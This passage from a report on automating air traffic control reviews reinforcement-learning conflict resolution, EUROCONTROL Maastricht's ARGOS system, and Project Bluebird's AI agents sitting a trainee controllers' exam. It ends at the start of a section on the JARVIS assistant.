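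MAHALO in effect had working controllers compare the two methods, since its group advice imitated controllers' solutions and its optimised advice did not. The controllers did not consistently rate either kind of advice higher, which gives little reason to think that controllers will always prefer advice learned from their colleagues.

*CDRTrainer* (2026), a small demonstration program for conflicts at a single level, combines reinforcement learning with expert demonstrations and human feedback. The European JARVIS project has compared advice learned from controllers' decisions with advice based on expert judgement in simulator tests with eight experienced controllers, according to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*.

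### What the simulations leave out

Kent and colleagues list perfect information and unconstrained manoeuvring among the idealised assumptions common in this research. Aziz and Wei, for example, assume that every aircraft knows the exact position and speed of the others. Carvell and colleagues point out that many researchers leave out level changes, although aircraft need them to reach their cruising level, to land and to meet agreements between sectors. They also criticise one of the more realistic earlier systems for penalising only losses of separation, and not clearances that depend on a later correction.

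Acting on advice also takes time. In *Conflict Detection and Resolution Considering Human–Machine and Air–Ground Interaction*, Chen, Ren and colleagues describe the steps between a program's recommendation and the aircraft's turn. The controller reviews the advice, makes a decision and speaks to the crew, who have to understand the instruction and carry it out. The controller can do only one of these tasks at a time, and may already be busy with another flight.

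Two aircraft are flying at 480 knots towards a right-angle crossing, each 42 nautical miles from it. If one immediately turns 10 degrees to pass behind the other, they will pass 5.2 miles apart. A program that looks for the smallest safe turn might well recommend this. But if the turn starts 30 seconds later, each aircraft will have flown another 4 miles, and they will pass only 4.7 miles apart, which is a loss of separation. Wind or a slow turn could also use up the margin.

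Chen and colleagues' optimiser reserves time for the controller to decide and speak. It never schedules two tasks at once, and it favours turning points whose surroundings are also free of conflict, so that a slightly early or late turn does not cause one. It updates its advice every few seconds as the traffic develops. These features do not depend on optimisation. Researchers could add random delays to the simulator in which a learning agent trains, so that the agent learns to leave a larger margin.

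Rare failures are harder to test for. If an agent completes n independent episodes without a loss of separation, the true rate of such losses could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A thousand clean episodes therefore cannot rule out a rate of one loss in 333 episodes. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean episodes, or more than 170 years of simulated traffic if each lasts 30 minutes. Fast computers can simulate that much traffic, but the result applies only to the kinds of equipment failure, wind and pilot behavior that the simulator includes.

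Unlike a rule-based program, a neural network has no list of rules that an engineer can read to see what it will do in an unusual case. *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control* (Hamm, 2026) applies methods such as heat maps of an agent's actions to make its choices easier to follow. These methods may help a developer find faults, but they don't prove that there are none.

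### Safety filters and training with errors

One reply to these objections is to put a simpler program around the learned policy. *SARL* (ICML 2026) describes an agent that changes only one thing at a time, such as the heading, and has a separate "shield" based on aviation rules. Whether a filter helps depends on what it does. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tests two kinds of filter on small delivery drones in BlueSky, with about 65 drones per episode.

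Their drones rely on satellite navigation, which tall buildings and deliberate interference can disturb. In the tests, reported positions were wrong by up to 60 metres along each axis and speeds by up to 2 metres a second, always in the direction that hid the danger. Both filters first work out the worst traffic situation consistent with the reports. The action filter then calculates a safety margin h for each pair of drones:

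h = |r|² − D² + α(r·v)

Here r is the position of one drone relative to the other, v is its relative velocity, D is the minimum distance of 100 metres, and α sets how much the closing speed matters. The filter replaces any speed change that would shrink h by more than 20 percent in the next second. The observation filter gives the policy worst-case positions and speeds, so that other drones seem closer than reported, but doesn't change the policy's choice.

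The action filter made almost no difference, but the observation filter cut the average number of times drones came within 100 metres of each other from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode. Zongo and Wei's explanation is that the action filter checks only the next second, so it interrupts learned sequences of speed changes that work over many seconds. A filter that checked further ahead, as Agent Mallard's simulations are meant to, might do better.

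The observation filter also has drawbacks. When navigation was accurate, it raised close encounters from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode because the policy reacted to dangers that did not exist. The filter also relies on reported headings being correct. It adds no proof of safety to that of the policy itself, whereas an action filter can guarantee that its own condition holds, which may matter more to a regulator.

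Training can also include errors. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, trained drones against a simulated adversary. With a set probability, the adversary shifts each part of the reported traffic state by the largest plausible error, in whichever direction most lowers the network's estimate of future reward. The reward still depends on the true positions. These drones had almost no collisions when up to 35 percent of the reports were corrupted, and did better than drones trained without the adversary.

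Ordinary random errors seem to matter less than an adversary's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty* (Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared a drone agent trained with random position errors to one trained without them, and found only a minor difference in losses of separation. Both agents had fewer losses than MVP, an established geometric method. Random errors may partly cancel out over several reports, whereas an adversary's errors do not. Neither experiment covers late or misheard instructions, so they answer only part of the objection about idealised simulations.

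### Shared benchmarks

Progress in the field is hard to measure because researchers rarely solve the same problem. Many of them use the BlueSky simulator, but they have no common test. Brittain and Wei required 3 nautical miles between airliners, Aziz and Wei counted air taxis that came within 500 feet, and Zongo and Wei counted drones that came within 100 metres, so a "near-zero" rate means something different in each study.

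Li and colleagues describe BlueSky-Gym, a set of ready-made training problems built on BlueSky that lets researchers compare algorithms on identical traffic, but they built their own airspace for their experiments. A benchmark would also need to include factors that most simulations omit, such as wind, pilot delay and a count of instructions, or it would reward agents for solving an easier problem. Carvell and colleagues want even early agents to meet performance objectives adapted from a real course for trainee controllers. These objectives require a wide range of instructions and a strict definition of safety.

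## ARGOS at Maastricht: software for routine traffic

EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre plans to let software control real flights without a controller approving each clearance, starting with the easiest ones. The system, ARGOS (ATC Real Ground-breaking Operational System), is still under development and would leave difficult flights to controllers.

The centre controls aircraft above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany. According to EUROCONTROL (2026), it handled 1,829,242 flights in 2025, or about 5,000 a day. Much of this traffic is complex. EUROCONTROL's *Bridging Research and Operations* (2023) reports that 80 percent of the centre's traffic is climbing or descending, because major airports such as Amsterdam and Frankfurt lie below or next to its airspace.

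### Why start with simple traffic

The idea for ARGOS came from the quiet hours between 1 and 3 in the morning, according to EUROCONTROL's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019). A 2017 study at the centre had found no systematic approach to automation and had questioned the common belief that automating one task after another would eventually lead to full automation.

Hendrickx, in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, describes two ways to automate air traffic control. On "Path A", software gradually takes over more functions for all flights. It first helps controllers decide, then makes most of the decisions while they monitor it. On "Path B", software takes full control early, but only of simple traffic, and handles more traffic as it improves. The centre chose Path B to avoid the monitoring stage, which it considers inevitable on Path A.

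Experiments with unreliable aids give good reason to avoid that stage, since people who mainly monitor software find it hard to take over. In *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, a doctoral thesis based on experiments with Maastricht controllers, De Rooij (2025) adds that checking a proposed solution can take a controller as long as finding one. If the software and the controller each have their own flights, neither has to check every decision the other makes.

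De Rooij compares Path B to Waymo's taxis, which operate without a driver but only in certain areas. The comparison is imperfect because a taxi company can keep its cars to certain streets, while simple flights cross the same sectors as difficult ones. Sometimes the software will control one of two conflicting aircraft and the controller the other. This "mixed conflict" is less likely at night, when most flights in a sector may be simple.

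### What ARGOS has to do

Hendrickx's list of requirements separates what ARGOS must do from what it should try to do. ARGOS must keep traffic free of conflicts, using a horizontal margin that grows with look-ahead time. The margins were smaller in the 2019 prototype.

| Time ahead | 2019 prototype | Later requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 NM | 5 NM |
| 1 minute | 5.5 NM | 6 NM |
| 8 minutes | 6.5 NM | 8 NM |

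At eight minutes, the later margin leaves 3 miles for prediction errors, which is enough if the gap between two aircraft shrinks up to 22.5 knots faster than predicted (3 ÷ (8/60)). The earlier margin covered only about 11 knots. The larger margin also leads to more instructions. For example, if two aircraft are due to pass 7 miles apart in eight minutes, the 2019 prototype would leave them alone, but the later version has to act.

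Within these limits, ARGOS should try to send each flight straight to the point where it leaves the airspace. It should climb a flight to its exit level as soon as possible and bring it down as late as possible, since jets generally burn less fuel at higher levels. It also has to put flights in order at the exit and keep them inside the centre's own airspace. More advanced requirements include avoiding active military areas and resolving conflicts among several aircraft at once.

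Solutions also have to be stable. When a left turn and a right turn are almost equally good, the best plan can change from one radar update to the next, and a program that always switches to the better plan would confuse controllers and pilots. The reinforcement learning agent that averaged 81 instructions for two aircraft had a similar fault.

Controllers also need to know why ARGOS chose a plan. The 2019 slides list questions its display should answer, such as why a flight is on a heading instead of a direct route, why it has not started to climb, and what rate of climb the program assumed.

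### Which parts use machine learning

According to EUROCONTROL, ARGOS predicts flight paths with explicit equations of motion, and machine learning may supply the speeds used in them. Hendrickx also lists climb and descent rates as values that could be learned. A model would estimate these values from the aircraft type, airline, airports, temperature and other details. Engineers would train the model in advance, so it would not change while in use. People set the rules about margins, routes and levels.

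Climb rates matter because a horizontal margin does not protect against errors in level. If the program expects an aircraft to climb at 2,000 feet a minute but the aircraft climbs at only 1,500, it will be 2,000 feet lower than predicted after four minutes. It could then be at the same level as an aircraft that it should have passed well above. A learned model could reduce such errors for typical flights, but an unusually heavy aircraft might still climb more slowly than the model predicts.

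### How much authority ARGOS would have

De Rooij describes four levels of automation for ARGOS, adapted from Hendrickx's work.

| Level | What ARGOS does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggests a plan for every flight and carries out approved plans by data link | Approves or rejects plans, and instructs flights without data link |
| 2 | Controls the flights that an algorithm assigns to it | Controls the others and can take back any flight |
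| 3 | Controls all flights and warns of any outside its "comfort zone" | Monitors when asked, or takes back those flights |
| 4 | Controls all flights | Nothing |

At Level 1 the controller has to check every plan, which is the drawback Path B should avoid. De Rooij reports that the centre intends to introduce this level gradually, to test the system and build controllers' trust. Path B therefore looks much like Path A at first.

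Level 2 is closer to the original idea, but controllers must still monitor simple flights if they remain responsible for all flights. Parys and Hendrickx's *MUAC CONOPS 2030*, the centre's plan for the decade, describes software that controls simple flights "under full control and supervision of controllers". In the 2019 slides, a controller was expected to be "barely in the loop" for such flights. These descriptions are hard to reconcile because nobody can properly supervise flights they are barely following.

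The contradiction would disappear if controllers were no longer responsible for the software's flights, but current law does not allow that change. De Rooij, Stienstra and colleagues (2023), in *Contributing Factors to Flight-Centric Complexity in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, describe it as the plan's last stage, in which ARGOS would control a whole sector of simple traffic and no controller would monitor it.

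### Telling basic flights from non-basic ones

The centre calls a flight "basic" if it needs little attention, for example because it crosses at a constant high level, away from other traffic. A "non-basic" flight may have to change level several times or cross the paths of several others. If only flights at a constant level counted as basic, ARGOS could handle at most about a fifth of the centre's traffic. To be of much use during the day, it will also need to handle some climbing and descending flights.

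De Rooij, Stienstra and colleagues tested whether controllers agree on what makes a flight complex. Fifteen Maastricht controllers, five for each of three sectors, each looked at 36 still pictures of traffic. In each picture, they rated the complexity of one highlighted flight from 0 to 100 and marked the other flights that influenced their rating.

All five controllers agreed on whether to mark a flight in about 86 percent of cases, but most of these flights obviously did not matter. At least one controller marked the flight in 408 cases, and all five marked it in only 89 of those, or 22 percent. A machine-learning model picked out 79 of the 89. The most useful clues were how close the two aircraft would come and whether their levels overlapped.

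Predicting the complexity rating was much harder. A second model explained only about 16 percent of the variation in ratings, even though the researchers gave it the flights each controller had marked. Operational software would have to identify those flights itself. The still pictures also came from a single moment of traffic in each sector, so performance on other days could be worse.

This does not rule out the plan, because ARGOS needs only to recognise flights that are clearly simple. De Rooij concludes that the experiment reliably identified flights at both ends of the scale. Wrongly classifying a flight as basic is the more serious mistake, because ARGOS may then take a flight it cannot handle well, while the opposite mistake only gives a controller some unnecessary work. The centre could therefore start with a strict threshold for basic flights and accept that many simple ones will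 stay with controllers.

A flight can also change category, for example when a storm blocks its route or a nearby aircraft starts to climb. At level 2 the controller can take it back, and at level 3 ARGOS should warn the controller. *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (De Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024) suggests reassigning a flight when its complexity passes a threshold. With a single threshold, a flight close to it could keep switching between ARGOS and the controller. Two thresholds would help prevent this. On a complexity scale of 0 to 100, for example, ARGOS might hand a flight to the controller at 40 and take it back only below 25. The warning would also have to come early enough for the controller to understand the situation before acting.

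### Checking clearances against the aircraft's reports

ARGOS would send its clearances by data link. A pilot's acceptance shows the crew received a message, but not that they entered it correctly, so Hendrickx's design compares each instruction with information the aircraft sends back.

| Instruction | What the ground system checks |
|---|---|
| New level | The level the crew has selected |
| New route | The route in the aircraft's flight management system |
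| New transponder code | The code the aircraft is sending |
| New radio frequency | A report under a newer data link standard |

If ARGOS clears an aircraft to 36,000 feet and the crew selects 37,000 by mistake, the ground system can detect the mismatch before the aircraft passes its cleared level. A spoken readback might miss this error, because a pilot can repeat an instruction correctly and then enter it wrongly. But the check cannot show that the clearance was safe or that the aircraft has started to climb. Radar is still needed to confirm what the aircraft does.

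Route checks depend on ADS-C, which sends the route and predicted levels from the aircraft's flight management system to the ground. In 2024 about 130 of the centre's 5,500 daily flights, or 2.4 percent, had such a connection. De Rooij reports that the centre expected 800 in 2026, and that European rules will require the equipment on newly built aircraft from 2028. Until more aircraft have it, ARGOS could check level changes on many more flights than route changes.

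Data link is also slower than speech, and ICAO advises against using it for urgent instructions. ARGOS therefore has to resolve conflicts early. If one appears late, a controller will probably have to step in by radio.

### Trials with controllers

Project leader Hendrickx says Maastricht controllers have taken part in developing ARGOS from the start, and describes automation in the project slides as "not a threat". This is Hendrickx's account rather than a survey of controllers. The published experiments used a simpler program than ARGOS to test the idea of controllers sharing a sector with software.

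In de Rooij, Tisza and Borst's experiment, six Maastricht controllers each worked for 90 minutes with a rule-based program that could change only flight levels. They decided which flights to hand over to the program and could take them back at any time. The program resolved conflicts between its own flights, but the controllers had to resolve any conflicts between its flights and theirs.

The controllers delegated flights to the program for 77 percent of the total flight time but still issued 51 percent of the clearances. They often took a flight back to give it a more direct route, which the program could not do, and then returned it to the program. Most of them ignored the researchers' suggestions about which flights to delegate. Their trust in the program was very low after a short training session and largely recovered once they had seen it work.

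All six controllers said they paid less attention to the automated flights, although they knew they were responsible for them. One was surprised by a short-term conflict alert between an automated flight and one of his own. He had not noticed the automated aircraft among "a sea of blue aircraft" (the program's flights were shown in blue). One event in six runs is little evidence of how often this would happen, but such failures are to be expected when controllers are responsible for flights they are not following, and Path B does not prevent them.

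De Rooij, Tisza and Borst recommend letting the software resolve mixed conflicts too. The controller and the software might then react to each other, for example by both descending their aircraft. Assigning flights that affect each other all to the controller or all to the software would avoid many of these cases. A larger experiment in de Rooij's thesis compared this approach with a simpler one based on traffic flows. Controllers preferred it, and it made traffic slightly more efficient. They also needed the software to be able to give the same instructions they could and follow the same agreements with neighbouring sectors.

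Both experiments left out software failures, wind and delays in pilots' responses. The 2019 ARGOS prototype did include random delays by simulated pilots, but EUROCONTROL does not seem to have published results from it.

### What the centre uses in 2026

The project's first tools leave every decision to controllers. Since 2020, colours in the controllers' menus have shown which levels are occupied. The newer Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display covers combinations of level and heading up to eight minutes ahead.

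EUROCONTROL still describes ARGOS as a future system on its website, and there seems to be no report of it controlling live traffic, even at night.

### Would controllers keep their skills?

Under Path B, controllers would still find and resolve difficult conflicts themselves, which should preserve their skills better than watching software do it. With little traffic to practise on during the COVID-19 pandemic, controllers reported losing skills and needed extra time in simulators, and Maastricht introduced intensive training. Hendrickx also notes that working a quiet sector was boring.

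Controllers who handled only difficult flights would lose the relief that simple flights give them between harder tasks, and trainees would have no simple flights to learn from. Controllers would also get less practice at keeping track of a whole sector, which they would have to do if ARGOS failed. No published trial seems to have followed controllers working this way for months.

Hendrickx expects ARGOS to give controllers more time for simulator training, which could make up for some of the lost practice. But Hendrickx also promises "less stress but more traffic" in the same slides, and the centre cannot use the same spare time for both training and extra traffic. A controller there might now handle 20 to 25 flights in a large sector. If ARGOS took half the flights and the centre doubled the traffic, a failure could leave that controller with 40 to 50 flights, which is much the same backup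 problem as in NASA's trials.

The benefit for skills may also shrink as ARGOS improves. Path B extends automation to more kinds of traffic, so controllers would eventually handle only unusual cases. They would then get little practice in ordinary traffic and might spend most of their time waiting, which is what the centre chose Path B to avoid.

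## Project Bluebird: AI agents take a trainee controller's exam

Project Bluebird, a British research partnership, gives its AI agents a whole sector of simulated traffic, whereas ARGOS would start with easy flights and leave the rest to controllers. Instructors grade the Bluebird agents on the exercises that NATS uses to examine trainee controllers. No agent had passed by August 2025, the date of the latest published attempt.

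The partners are NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for AI and data science. Public research funds and NATS pay for the work, which involves more than 40 specialists, according to NATS's *Project Bluebird*. NATS hopes that the agents will one day advise controllers. Karp and Iannotta report in the magazine *Aerospace America* that the team first wants to see how far it can get in building an independent controller, and would then turn to uses that regulators might accept sooner, such as decision support.

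### A digital twin of London's airspace

The agents work in a digital twin of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre handles. Pepper and colleagues built the twin from records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including radar tracks, flight plans, controllers' clearances and the agreements between sectors.

A user chooses one or more sectors for an agent to control. Aircraft outside those sectors repeat their recorded flights. When an aircraft enters one of the agent's sectors, the simulator takes over and the aircraft follows the agent's clearances after a realistic pilot delay. The agent gets a wind forecast, but the wind acting on the aircraft can differ from it.

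The twin also varies how aircraft perform. It starts from BADA, EUROCONTROL's standard equations for how each aircraft type climbs and descends. A machine-learning model trained on past flights then replaces BADA's fixed values for speed, thrust and drag with random values from a realistic range. Two Boeing 737s with the same clearance will therefore descend differently, as they do in reality, but the equations still rule out physically impossible flights.

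Pepper and colleagues checked the model against a week of recorded traffic from July 2019, using its single most likely prediction for each flight. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA. Even the smaller error, if it persisted, would put the predicted level wrong by 1,000 feet in less than two minutes, so an agent that relies on one predicted path will often be wrong about when a descending aircraft reaches a level.

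The exam requires a different kind of accuracy because its exercises contain conflicts that instructors designed by hand. A small change in how fast an aircraft climbs could remove a conflict or create one. The team therefore built a separate predictor to imitate the training college's simulator. They replayed clearances from trainees' past runs in the twin, for the same aircraft at the same times, and compared the flight paths with the originals.

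Instructors suggested that errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles or 500 feet would not matter. In the three exam exercises, between 92 and 100 percent of aircraft stayed within both limits, and the average errors were about a quarter of a mile and less than 40 feet. Carvell and colleagues checked the remaining aircraft by hand to make sure the planned conflicts were unchanged.

These checks give good reason to trust the exam exercises, but less reason to trust the twin as a copy of real traffic. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out the evidence needed to assure the twin for its intended use, but they do not yet claim to have assured it. The twin does not support holding patterns, for example, and it treats an instruction to fly at a given speed "or greater" as one to fly at exactly that speed.

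### What the exam tests

New NATS trainees take a five-month course called Area Basic, which follows requirements set by British law. They work through about 30 practice exercises in a simulator, in a fictional sector called Medway, and then sit exam exercises they have not seen before. Carvell and colleagues adapted the course for software over a year of workshops with controllers and instructors, and call the result Machine Basic Training.

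Instructors assess 39 of the course's objectives, such as "Identify separation problems", in practical exercises. They test others, such as knowledge of aviation law, in written and oral exams, which the agents do not take. The researchers translated the 39 practical objectives into 64 specific behaviours, but they do not assess 22 of these and assess three only in part.

| Competency | In the agents' exam? |
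|---|---|
| Safety | Yes |
| Controlling (effective use of headings, levels and timing) | Yes |
| Planning | Yes |
| Coordination | Partly: agents must meet agreed exit conditions but do not negotiate them |
| Communication | No: agents send instructions as text |
| Human factors | No |

Agents can practise on the training exercises as often as their developers like, but the exam exercises stay hidden. Each agent controls three exam exercises for 30 minutes apiece and gives clearances to the simulated aircraft without anyone's approval. An instructor watches each run and writes a report, grading every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved.

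A certified assessor then reads the reports together and decides whether the candidate is satisfactory in each competency. The candidate must be satisfactory in all of them to pass, but there is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated mistake will usually not fail a candidate, though a repeated one may.

### Do instructors agree with each other?

An exam that relies on judgement is useful only if different instructors give similar grades. Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 half-hour runs in the twin, some by trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors grade each one independently.

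The researchers measured agreement between instructors with Spearman's correlation and Kendall's W. Spearman's correlation compares how two instructors rank the runs, and is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Its average over all pairs of instructors was 0.59. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Agreement was clearly lower when the researchers shuffled each instructor's scores at random, so the real figures are very unlikely to be due to chance.

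The two figures are almost the same piece of evidence. If m instructors rank every run without ties, then:

average Spearman correlation = (mW − 1)/(m − 1)

With seven instructors and a W of 0.64, this gives 0.58.

Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong, but with a correlation of 0.59, two instructors can still rank many of the same runs differently. Grades from a single instructor are therefore fairly noisy. A standard formula for combining raters suggests that averaging three instructors' grades would raise the reliability to about 0.81.

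Instructors agreed with each other about the agents' runs as closely as they did about the trainees' runs. This suggests that machine behaviour is not unusually hard to grade. The instructors could still share a bias if they were all a little stricter, or more lenient, with software than with trainees.

### Hawk and Falcon

The first two candidates take very different approaches, but neither uses machine learning to choose its clearances. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote from interviews with controllers, instructors' comments on practice exercises, and training materials. One set of rules deals with safety and conflicts, and another is meant to shorten routes and get aircraft to their cruising levels sooner. For example, if two aircraft need to swap levels, Hawk can turn each slightly away from the other before changing their levels.

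Falcon is an optimiser. It represents each aircraft's plan as a series of points and levels, and improves the plans with a method called CMA-ES, which borrows from evolution:

1. Falcon generates a batch of random variations on its current plans.
2. It scores each variation for safety, efficiency and whether aircraft reach their agreed exit conditions.
3. It moves its starting point towards the best variations, and adjusts how widely it searches in each direction.
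4. It repeats the process with a new batch.

Suppose the first batch places a turning point 6 miles left, 2 miles left, 3 miles right and 7 miles right of the direct route, and only the two on the right avoid a conflict. Most points in the next batch will be to the right, and later batches will converge on the smallest detour that is still safe. The method needs no rules about how controllers work, so its plans may look strange to them.

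### The grades

Both agents took the exam in January 2025. Hawk retook it in August, after its developers had revised the agent. In the table, a pass means the assessor judged the competency satisfactory.

| Attempt | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

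Falcon passed coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. Hawk had no such guarantee. In January, three of its aircraft missed their exit levels, one of them so high that it affected two other sectors. The assessor noted that Hawk did not try to have this aircraft circle while it descended. Hawk's controlling earned higher marks than Falcon's in the individual runs because its techniques came from controllers, but the marks were not high enough to pass.

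Computing speed also affected the January results. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview for the air navigation industry body CANSO, Richard Cannon of NATS said the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. That agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon did not say which agent it was.

The assessor wrote that Hawk's plans in January were short-term and did not always take the wider picture into account. Hawk's developers changed its rules so that it found conflicts earlier, moved aircraft into position in advance, and gave more priority to exit levels. In August every aircraft reached its exit level, and the assessor found that Hawk consistently planned ahead.

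This shows that developers can learn what to fix from instructors' comments. It is less certain how well the improvement would carry over to new traffic, because Hawk seems to have taken the same three exercises both times, and by August its developers had detailed comments on its mistakes in them. An exercise that was new to both Hawk and its developers would have tested this better.

Hawk failed only one competency, but it was the most important one. Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a passing grade, which is true by the number of competencies it passed.

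### Failing safety without losing separation

Both agents failed on safety, although neither let aircraft get too close. The assessor found several situations in which Falcon had not ensured separation, and counted six such failures and one unsafe clearance for Hawk. Hawk averaged about one fault every 13 minutes over three half-hour exercises.

The unsafe clearance involved what the assessor called "retrospective headings". Suppose an agent tells an aircraft to descend through the level of another on a crossing route, and 30 seconds later turns the two away from each other. They pass 6 miles apart, and a program that counts losses of separation records none. But for those 30 seconds, preventing a possible loss of separation depended on an instruction the agent had not yet given. If another pilot had been talking on the frequency, the turn might have come too late. Giving the headings first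 would have produced almost the same flight paths without that risk.

Software can check part of this standard by simulating what would happen if the agent gave no further instructions, and the twin already includes such measures. Instructors also expect a plan to remain safe if an aircraft climbs slowly, the wind changes or a pilot responds late. Deciding how much of each to allow for takes some judgement. Carvell and colleagues plan to turn instructors' comments into numerical goals, train agents on them, and then ask experts whether the resulting behaviour is what they meant. The experts' review matters because an agent may find a way to score well without controlling safely.

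### Mallard: simulate before acting

Agent Mallard, a newer rule-based program, includes this check in every decision. Kent and colleagues designed it for a future form of airspace in which aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes. Each route has a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side, so the two outer lanes are 7 miles apart. Aircraft must stay within 1 mile of their lane, which keeps those in opposite outer lanes at least 5 miles apart (7 − 1 − 1). Mallard chooses among lanes, levels and speeds, and never has to pick a heading.

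It repeats the following steps every few seconds:

1. Mallard draws up the most efficient plan for each aircraft in the sector, and for those due to enter within 15 minutes, as if there were no other traffic.
2. It simulates up to an hour of flight in the twin, with different winds, slow pilot responses and a loss of radio contact.
3. If the simulation shows a conflict, it takes the earliest one, classifies it by the aircraft's directions, speeds and changes of level, and tries a ranked list of solutions. For two aircraft flying head-on, the first is to move them into opposite outer lanes.
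4. It changes only the part of each plan that caused the conflict, then simulates the whole sector again. If a conflict remains, it tries to solve that one too. If it cannot, it backtracks, undoing the last change and trying the next solution on the list.
5. It accepts the first complete plan that is safe in every simulated case, and issues each clearance when its conditions are met.

Suppose aircraft A and B are flying toward each other head-on, and moving them into the outer lanes puts A in conflict with C. Mallard might then have C descend. If no change to A or C works, it returns A and B to their original lanes and has one of them descend instead.

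Mallard ties its clearances to conditions rather than clock times. For example, it might tell an aircraft to return to its route after passing another, so the clearance still works if the wind delays them both. Mallard also cannot reverse a change, such as a move to the right-hand lane, until the conflict that caused it has passed. This should prevent the frequent changes of plan seen in the reinforcement-learning agents.

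The search stops after three changes in a row. This keeps it manageable, but an hour of busy traffic could easily contain four separate conflicts, and Mallard would fail unless one change solved two of them. Kent and colleagues say they can raise the limit, but this would greatly increase the number of possible combinations. With five solutions for each conflict, three changes allow up to 125 combinations (5³) and six allow up to 15,625 (5⁶), although Mallard's rules would exclude many of them. When the search fails, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller.

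Speed may be a bigger problem. According to Pepper and colleagues, the twin simulates a single sector about 50 times faster than real time. At that rate, an hour of traffic takes about 72 seconds, and Mallard may need to simulate many versions of that hour within a few seconds. It would need a much faster predictor or, as Kent and colleagues suggest, many computers working in parallel. Without either, its developers might have to shorten its planning, as happened with one of the agents in January 2025.

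Mallard has not taken the full exam. British controllers and instructors who went through examples with its developers said its reasoning broadly resembled their own. In early tests on a few of the simpler exercises, it resolved isolated conflicts without creating new ones. These results are encouraging, but Hawk's rules also came from controllers, and Hawk still failed on safety.

### Did the shadow trials take place?

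The project's main goal for 2026 was a shadow trial. Under the plan Karp and Iannotta describe, live flight data would go from NATS's operations building into the twin, where an agent would instruct digital copies of the aircraft. Data would flow only one way, so nothing the agent did could affect a real flight. Researchers would then compare the agent's performance with that of the controllers on duty.

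In an earlier test using recorded traffic, an agent controlled the London Middle sector, between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, while human controllers handled the sector above. The Turing Institute called the results "promising" but gave no figures.

Keane and colleagues reported in 2026 that the project had recently gained access to a live data stream and was aiming for the world's first live shadow trial of a sector. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (March 2026) reports two awards for the project but does not mention a trial. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a trial or its results. Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* had reported that the project would end in 2026, which would leave little time for a trial.

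Even a successful shadow trial would be hard to interpret. Once the agent turns an aircraft that the real controller left alone, the digital copy and the real flight are in different places. The agent and the controller are then handling different traffic, and the agent's results depend on how well the digital twin predicts what the aircraft would have done. Controllers in the next sector also react to the real flight, not the copy. The trial would be most informative about the agent's first few decisions in each situation, which experts could compare directly with the controller's.

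In autumn 2025, NATS used BLADE, a platform based on the twin, to assess applicants for controller training (NATS, 2026). Project Bluebird has also released a public version of the twin, *BluebirdATC*, and is running a competition for people who want to build their own agents.

### The limits of the exam

The exam covers an early stage of training. A trainee who passes moves on to more advanced courses and is still far from controlling real aircraft alone, since the whole training takes about three years. Medway is also a fictional sector designed to teach particular skills. A real sector has its own agreements with neighbours, busy periods and difficult areas, so controllers have to learn each sector separately.

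Leaving out the radio makes the task considerably easier. Agents do not have to notice when a pilot mishears an instruction, and the twin lets them instruct several aircraft at once, which a controller on one radio frequency cannot do.

The exam also leaves out much of the uncertainty that makes real traffic hard to control. Its aircraft behave like those in the college's simulator, without the random variation that the twin can add. Carvell and colleagues intend to include this variation in a new set of public exercises. The current exercises belong to NATS and are not public, so the new set would also let other research groups test their agents on a comparable exam.

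Each attempt lasts 90 minutes, far too short to show how often an agent would make a rare but serious mistake. Falcon's search is also partly random, so it might earn different grades if it repeated the exercises. More runs would help, but each one takes an instructor half an hour. Developers could run thousands of exercises automatically and send instructors the ones in which an agent came closest to a serious mistake.

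A pass would also mean less for an agent than for a trainee. The exam tests a few skills, and instructors can reasonably assume that a person who has them also has ordinary untested abilities, such as recognising an unfamiliar situation and asking for help. An agent may control Medway well without being able to do either. The exam is therefore more useful for finding faults than for showing that an agent is ready for real traffic.

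## Simulator trials of digital assistants: JARVIS, AWARE and DLR's digital controller

Three recent European projects have tested software that works beside a controller, unlike Project Bluebird's agents, which control a simulated sector alone. The JARVIS assistant ranks possible solutions to a conflict by how well they match controllers' preferences. AWARE's assistant picks one solution, explains it and may carry it out. DIRC, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), takes over part of the controller's work.

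| | JARVIS | AWARE | DIRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information it uses | Solutions from a separate conflict tool | Flight plans, radar, airspace data and weather; the project also tracks the controller's attention | Traffic in the sector |
| What it proposes | A ranking of those solutions | One solution per conflict, with reasons | Information and recommendations |
| What it may do itself | Nothing, in the published descriptions | Carry out its solution, in one of two modes | Take on some tasks and instruct aircraft |
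| How the controller overrules it | By choosing another solution | By cancelling with a right-click | Not specified in DLR's announcements |

### JARVIS: learned preferences on top of a conflict tool

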